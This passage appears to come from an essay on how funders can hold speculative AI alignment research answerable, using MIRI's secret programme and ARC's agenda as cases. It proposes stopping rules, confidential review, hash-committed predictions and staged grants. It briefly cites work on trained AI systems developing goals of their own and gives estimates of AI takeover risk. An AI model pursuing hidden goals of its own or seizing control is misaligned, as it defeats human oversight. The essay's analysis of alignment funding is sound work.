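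The way the work ended took time away from the researchers' research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The process that led to the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and after that he had been applying for grants and jobs. If a two-year grant ends like this, the researchers may lose a quarter of the grant period. A fixed date and a period of reduced pay like the Howard Hughes institute's would have cost MIRI some money but saved some of that time.

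The first person to reply to MIRI's announcement asked for a post-mortem on its agent foundations work, but nobody in the discussion offered one. A funder could make a post-mortem a condition of the last payment, since the people who know most about why an agenda stalled will soon be busy with other work.

### ARC's window of 6–12 months

ARC's agenda gives a funder a chance to agree on a stopping condition before the result is known. Christiano saw a significant probability that, if ARC were failing, it would find out within 6–12 months. He was writing after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so that window closes some time in 2027. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by former ARC theorist David Matolcsi, Christiano called it good news that ARC would now either succeed or fail faster.

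His claim changes the meaning of a quiet year. In the model at the start, only success is visible, so silence is bad news. If an unsound agenda also tends to fail visibly, at a rate of μ a year, then silence is partly good news, because the failure has not happened:

odds after t quiet years = odds at the start × e^((μ − λ)t)

Christiano gave no number for "significant". If it means a 50% chance that ARC would visibly fail within a year if its approach were unsound, μ is about 0.7. With λ at 0.5, a quiet year would then raise a 10% estimate to 12%. If the chance of visible failure is 25%, the estimate would instead fall to 8%. Either way, the funder learns little from a quiet year and would learn most from a visible failure. Christiano's claim is therefore useful only if everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as failure.

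A funder could use two statements by ARC's researchers. Christiano, in a discussion under *Returning to ARC*, wrote that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. An ARC researcher said of random networks that, if no adequate algorithm for analysing them exists, ARC wants to learn this early and give up on the project. But failing to find an algorithm doesn't prove that none exists. Wu and colleagues list it as unknown whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper, or in narrow networks as the required accuracy rises. Without a deadline, ARC could keep both questions open indefinitely.

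A counterexample would give a quicker reason to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest testing the broad conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can match any other method, on problems far from neural networks, such as the average behaviour of Boolean circuits or of cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules). Finding a problem in one of these areas where sampling provably beats every mechanistic method would seriously weaken the conjecture. So far the results have instead favoured it, and by May 2026 the Alignment Research Center had reported fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one family of such problems, averages of random products.

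Results since then have been mixed. In the warm-up round of ARC's contest, on networks with eight hidden layers, the best entries appeared to be versions of ARC's cumulant method, combined with small trained networks that used its estimates as inputs. Many entrants seem to have used language models to help them. In Phase 1, though, sampling did best. The organisers at AIcrowd plan to announce the Phase 2 winners on 15 November, and a win for mechanistic methods would partly reverse ARC's setback in the summer.

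ARC has named a target for explaining trained networks but hasn't set a date for reaching it. Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be "a huge milestone". ARC's blog has listed no research result of this kind since May.

One person who replied to him claimed to have done it already, including for the 432-weight model that ARC could not fully explain. According to a summary that an AI model wrote for him, his program computes the network's accuracy from its weights and gets 0.953019, which exactly matches the accuracy found by sampling. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because sampling has some error, and it would take nearly 200 billion samples to reduce the typical error to half a millionth. Both figures probably came from the same test inputs,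 and the program probably sorted the network's mistakes instead of predicting them. The code is private, so nobody else has checked.

ARC could settle such claims, and hold itself to the result, by publishing a test. It could train new networks on the AlgZoo tasks, keep them secret, and check whether any method, including its own, estimates their accuracy more precisely than sampling does with the same computing power. A funder could then agree with ARC on what happens if ARC's method hasn't passed by the end of 2027, a few months after Christiano's window ends. Using the earlier illustrative figures for ARC's open problems about structure, failing the test would lower a 10% estimate to about 4%, the level at which the funder in the first example stops.

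## Secrecy, disclosure and grant terms

Outsiders can test ARC's methods because ARC publishes them. MIRI kept most of the programme it began in 2017 secret, so outsiders could not have set a test for that work or known whether it passed. The same difficulty could arise with any ambitious agenda, since a theory deep enough to make powerful AI safe might also help people build it sooner.

### MIRI's policy of 2018

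In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. He described the new programme only in outline and said that MIRI's researchers were writing software to test their intuitions. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step useful if only because others would learn from its consequences.

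Some of the reasons for secrecy concerned danger. Soares couldn't predict whether a better understanding of alignment would also make AI more capable, and he compared two older advances. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't speed anything up, and if MIRI's results were like that, MIRI ought to spread them widely. Probability theory doesn't tell anyone how to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and publishing results of that kind might bring dangerous AI closer. Nobody can easily tell the two kinds apart in advance, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

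The worry was also slowing the research. Soares reported that MIRI's researchers flinched away from ideas whose implications they hadn't yet thought through. At retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions secret, the researchers said they could think more freely.

Soares's other reasons were that few people would gain from reading MIRI's notes and that explaining them would take time from an urgent project. He thought MIRI was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines.

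He also said the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, help other researchers and get scientific feedback, and harder for prospective donors to know whether the work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. It now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint and MIRI had less need to persuade new donors.

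### What donors could still see

MIRI still published some work on agent foundations, which it described as relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers. One, on trained systems that develop goals of their own, appeared in 2019. The other was Soares's solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, and about a year later a supporter noted that it still hadn't come out. Donors could also see MIRI's budget and hiring target. It wanted ten new research staff in 2018–2019 and had gained two. Donors can use such figures to judge whether an organisation is growing, but not whether its research ideas are right.

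Independent reviewers had little other evidence. A donor who writes as Larks compared AI safety organisations' output with their budgets every year for six years. In 2018 he found that MIRI had published almost nothing that year. He didn't want donors to push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas to get funding, but he also didn't think people should get money just for saying they were doing important work in secret, because charlatans could say the same. MIRI might have published so little because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

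He printed his decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. He had given to MIRI for many years but could not "in good faith" do so again, given the lack of disclosure. MIRI's large budget and reserves were another reason. A year later his view had hardly changed.

He also argued in his review that new organisations should get their money from people who know them well, and that as they build up a record others can verify, they can turn to a larger pool of less expert donors. MIRI had built up such a record, but by going silent it became dependent again on people who knew it well.

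His critics had two main objections. One researcher, whose work MIRI funded, pointed out that a donor can judge an organisation by its public output even if it also does secret work. The donor can treat the secret work like administrative overhead, which produces nothing visible but may still be worth funding. This is sensible if the public work justifies the whole budget. But MIRI said in 2020 that the secret programme had been its largest focus and that its public work was not representative of the rest.

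Another commenter argued that little had changed, because few people had checked MIRI's work when it was open. Academics mostly ignored it, and the few outsiders who engaged tended to say they didn't see why it would succeed rather than point out a flaw. He had a point about people who checked the work on their own initiative. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy had paid for a review that found gaps in a proof, and nobody could commission such a review of papers they weren't allowed to see.

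The same commenter relied heavily on MIRI's annual reports. He wrote that if Soares hadn't admitted in the 2019 report that progress was slower than hoped, he would have feared that MIRI would suddenly announce, some years later, that it had increasingly realised the research was doomed. Larks gave that report little weight, since he thought organisations' accounts of their own success mostly reflect how salesy they are. A disappointing report is better evidence than a cheerful one, because the organisation has less reason to invent it. MIRI announced the failure a year later, so in this case the disappointing part of the report deserved more weight than the rest.

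### Grants made without seeing the work

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI under the policy and paid it more.

| Award | Amount | Period | Main stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction; less worry that a large grant would look like a special endorsement |
| February 2019, increased that November | $2,652,500 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee's votes set the sum |
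| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same |

The 2019 and 2020 grants together came to about $10.4 million. Open Philanthropy had aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget with the 2017 grant (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant provided $4.38 million a year for two years, about 60% of its predicted spending. That was three and a half times the 2017 grant's yearly amount.

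Open Philanthropy did not publish fuller reasons as its grants to MIRI grew. The page for the first grant under the policy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, refers readers to earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, and the 2020 page gives almost the same explanation. Neither page mentions the secrecy. The last research result that Open Philanthropy had discussed in public was therefore logical induction, which MIRI had finished before the secret programme began.

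That result was still somewhat relevant. Soares had written that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either, so a funder who trusted MIRI's choice of problems had a reason to trust it again. But choosing good mathematical problems is weak evidence that a team can replace the method everyone else uses to train AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* publicly explains how the sums were set. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material that the organisations submitted, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations. Members could also vote to save some of the money for later. The foundation then averaged the votes, which it preferred to a majority vote because averaging left room for individual judgement.

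Averaging can't add information that no committee member has. The foundation hasn't said whether any member saw MIRI's unpublished research. It did say that it was providing less accountability, oversight and vetting than it would like, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. It closed the committee in February 2022.

The warning matters because small donors often follow large ones. When Larks stopped his yearly reviews, he said it was partly because large funders dominated, and also because the reviews took time and his conflicts of interest were growing. If a large funder supports an organisation, it can give less when a small donor gives more, so the small donor's choice makes little difference. If the large funder has turned the organisation down, a small donor who disagrees is probably wrong. This reasoning is sound only if the large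 funder has looked closely, and here the funder said it had looked less closely than people believed.

### Whether secrecy was worth the cost

The earlier stopping model, in which one quiet year lowers a 10% estimate of soundness to 6.3%, assumes that researchers announce every success, but under secrecy they may not. If they announce only half, one quiet year lowers the estimate to 8.2%, and further quiet years can't lower it below 5.3%. If they announce none, the estimate stays at 10%.

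A funder has to weigh this loss against the danger that MIRI feared. Research that pays off only if alignment is hard has a small expected benefit, so even a small chance of harm can matter. On Christiano's figures, ARC's work lowers takeover risk by about 0.4 percentage points in expectation. If publishing an unfinished theory had a 1% chance of raising takeover risk by ten points, the expected harm would be 0.1 points, a quarter of that benefit.

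The risk of harm from publishing depends on the research. MIRI's new, secret programme sought an alternative to gradient descent that would be as broadly applicable, a result AI developers might use. Its work on decision theory, part of agent foundations, was much further from any product, so the case for secrecy was weaker there. MIRI still checked logical induction, another agent foundations result, for danger before releasing it.

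Soares acknowledged that the danger of publishing is a weaker argument for secrecy if deep learning was already close to producing very powerful AI. MIRI's theory would then have little time to influence what developers could build, and most of its effect would come from making their systems safer. He kept the results private because he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was near. But the nearer powerful AI is, the weaker his argument from danger becomes and the stronger his argument that explaining the results takes too long. A funder who expects powerful AI soon should therefore accept the argument about time more readily than the one about danger.

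A team that keeps its work secret because publishing it would be dangerous can still show it to a few trusted people. If the team instead wants time and freedom from scrutiny, even a confidential reader is a burden, because the team still has to explain half-formed ideas to someone. A funder should ask which reason applies before suggesting a way to share the work.

### Ways to check secret work

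Confidential review is the obvious compromise between secrecy and publication, and MIRI had already accepted it once, for logical induction in 2016. Larks proposed something similar for MIRI's secret years, with major donors reading the work and vouching for it to everyone else. He added that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not disclosed it. Small donors would have to know about such a review to be reassured by it.

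Few people can assess this research, and a confidential reviewer must also be discreet and independent of the team. Outsiders can't check the reviewers' reasoning. A funder could reduce this problem by asking two reviewers to write separate reports and publishing only their probabilities that the agenda is sound, once before the grant and once each year. Readers would learn nothing about the theory, but they would see whether the estimates changed.

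A team can also commit itself to predictions without revealing them. It runs a file of predictions through a public hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can find another text that produces the same string. The team publishes the string now and the file later, and anyone can check that they match. The file should include some random characters so that nobody can work out its contents by hashing guesses. The team should also tell the funder how many files it has, because a team that published twenty strings could later reveal only the files whose predictions came true.

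MIRI had suitable material for such a file. Soares wrote that many of his colleagues considered their work practically relevant because they had long-term models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". He also thought the new research gave researchers clearer guideposts than agent foundations had. If he was right, MIRI could have sealed a dated list of those feats, and donors could have checked in December 2020 which ones it had missed and when. He did make one public prediction, saying that none of them expected the research to die soon. Two years later, MIRI's leaders gave up on the research as their main focus.

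Delayed publication is another compromise, in which the team agrees to release its results after, say, two years unless a confidential reviewer finds a specific danger in them. This reverses MIRI's default by requiring a reason to withhold results rather than a reason to release them. Soares accepted that delay gives other people less time to build on a result and that they may waste effort rediscovering it.

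### Terms that make an agenda answerable

Public agendas need agreed conditions too, because a funder can read every paper and still not know what would count as failure. The simplest condition is that researchers give the funder their predictions before the work starts, so they can't decide afterwards that whatever they found was what they were looking for. Each prediction needs to state a result, a date, and the researchers' probability of reaching the result by then.

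Researchers will state low probabilities if the funder rewards them for beating expectations, and high ones if optimism wins grants. The funder can discourage both by scoring accuracy, for example with the Brier score, the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and a lower score is better. A team that gives each of five results a 70% chance and reaches two of them scores 0.33. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the team was more confident than its knowledge justified. Five predictions are too few to settle much, but a funder with twenty grants would soon learn whose probabilities to discount.

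Staged payments prevent automatic renewals by tying later money to a named result. Choosing that result is different here from choosing the most impressive milestone. Suppose a three-year grant costs $2 million a year and the agenda has a 10% chance of being sound. The funder can pay for all three years at once, or pay for the first and make the other two conditional on the named result.

| Condition for the last two years | Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Expected cost | Chance of funding a sound agenda to the end | Cost per sound agenda |
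|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $6.0 million | 10% | $60 million |
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | $3.4 million | 9% | $38 million |
| Demanding | 50% | 5% | $2.4 million | 5% | $48 million |

Meeting the demanding condition is much stronger evidence that a team's agenda is sound than meeting the lenient one, with a likelihood ratio of 10 rather than 3. But the lenient condition is better for deciding who gets the next payment, because it rejects few sound agendas and still removes most of the unsound ones. A funder can use the demanding condition for other decisions, such as whether to expand the team.

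A paid critic prevents the funder from hearing only from people who believe in the work. Unpaid critics are hard to keep. Larks, for example, stopped after six years of reviews, though a reader then offered to commission more. The funder should set the fee in advance and pay it whatever the critic concludes. The grant should require the team to answer the critic's questions for a fixed number of hours, and the critic should declare any ties to the team in print.

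Requiring researchers to publish negative results, for example in a post-mortem due before a grant's last payment, prevents other teams from spending years on the same mistake. This matters more when the work is secret, since outsiders can't tell which approaches the researchers have tried. MIRI's 2020 announcement of failure didn't describe the attempts in enough detail for another group to avoid repeating them. Fear of spreading dangerous ideas is a weaker reason for silence once a method has failed, though it still has some weight if some of the researchers still have hope in the theory, as at MIRI.

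An exit grant, such as the declining support the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists it drops, reduces what a team loses by admitting failure. Suppose a team has $1 million left for its second year and privately concludes that its idea won't work. If it says so, it loses the money. An exit grant worth six months' funding would halve that loss and still save the funder $500,000. The grant has to be smaller than what the team would get by carrying on, so that a team with real hope gains nothing by quitting.

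MIRI's history supports this idea, although it is only one case. When MIRI admitted failure in December 2020, the second year of its largest grant was still to come and it did not need to raise money that winter. Grants with so few conditions may therefore also have made it easier for MIRI to be honest. A funder who had tied the 2021 payment to success in the secret programme might have received a more optimistic report. Staged payments can encourage such optimism when there is no exit grant.

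Finally, a team that has good reason to change a milestone, as ARC did, needs an open rule for doing so, so that it can't quietly replace every milestone it is about to miss. The team keeps a dated public list of milestones, leaves the old one on it, and explains the change. If the old date has passed or is only a few weeks away, the funder counts a miss and then judges the team against the new milestone.

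### What the terms cost researchers

All of these terms take time. If a team of five that costs $1 million a year spends a month of each person's time on reports, that uses about $83,000 of the grant. If the reports let the funder avoid one hopeless year in ten, they save $100,000 on average, slightly more than they cost. A week each would cost about $19,000, and the funder would probably learn almost as much.

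Soares said that people don't realise, until they spend a long time in a closed room, how much of their attention goes into imagining how their research will look to others. For this reason MIRI told its researchers to choose the directions they found most compelling and not to worry about making their ideas easy to defend. Theorists working under a list of fixed targets have the opposite incentive and may pick problems because a funder will recognise the solution. MIRI was still making this argument years later, when *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* warned against doing only work with short and obvious links between an action and its benefit.

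The argument is a good reason to leave part of a grant free of targets. A funder might require predictions for half of a team's time and let the researchers spend the other half as they like, asking only for a paragraph on what they tried. The argument is a weaker reason to drop predictions entirely, because researchers can state what they expect without promising to pursue it.

The funder can also do most of the writing, as Dewey did when he summarized what he had learned from MIRI. A critic could spend an afternoon asking questions and then draft the annual report. The researchers would only have to correct it, and their corrections would show the funder where the critic had misunderstood the work.
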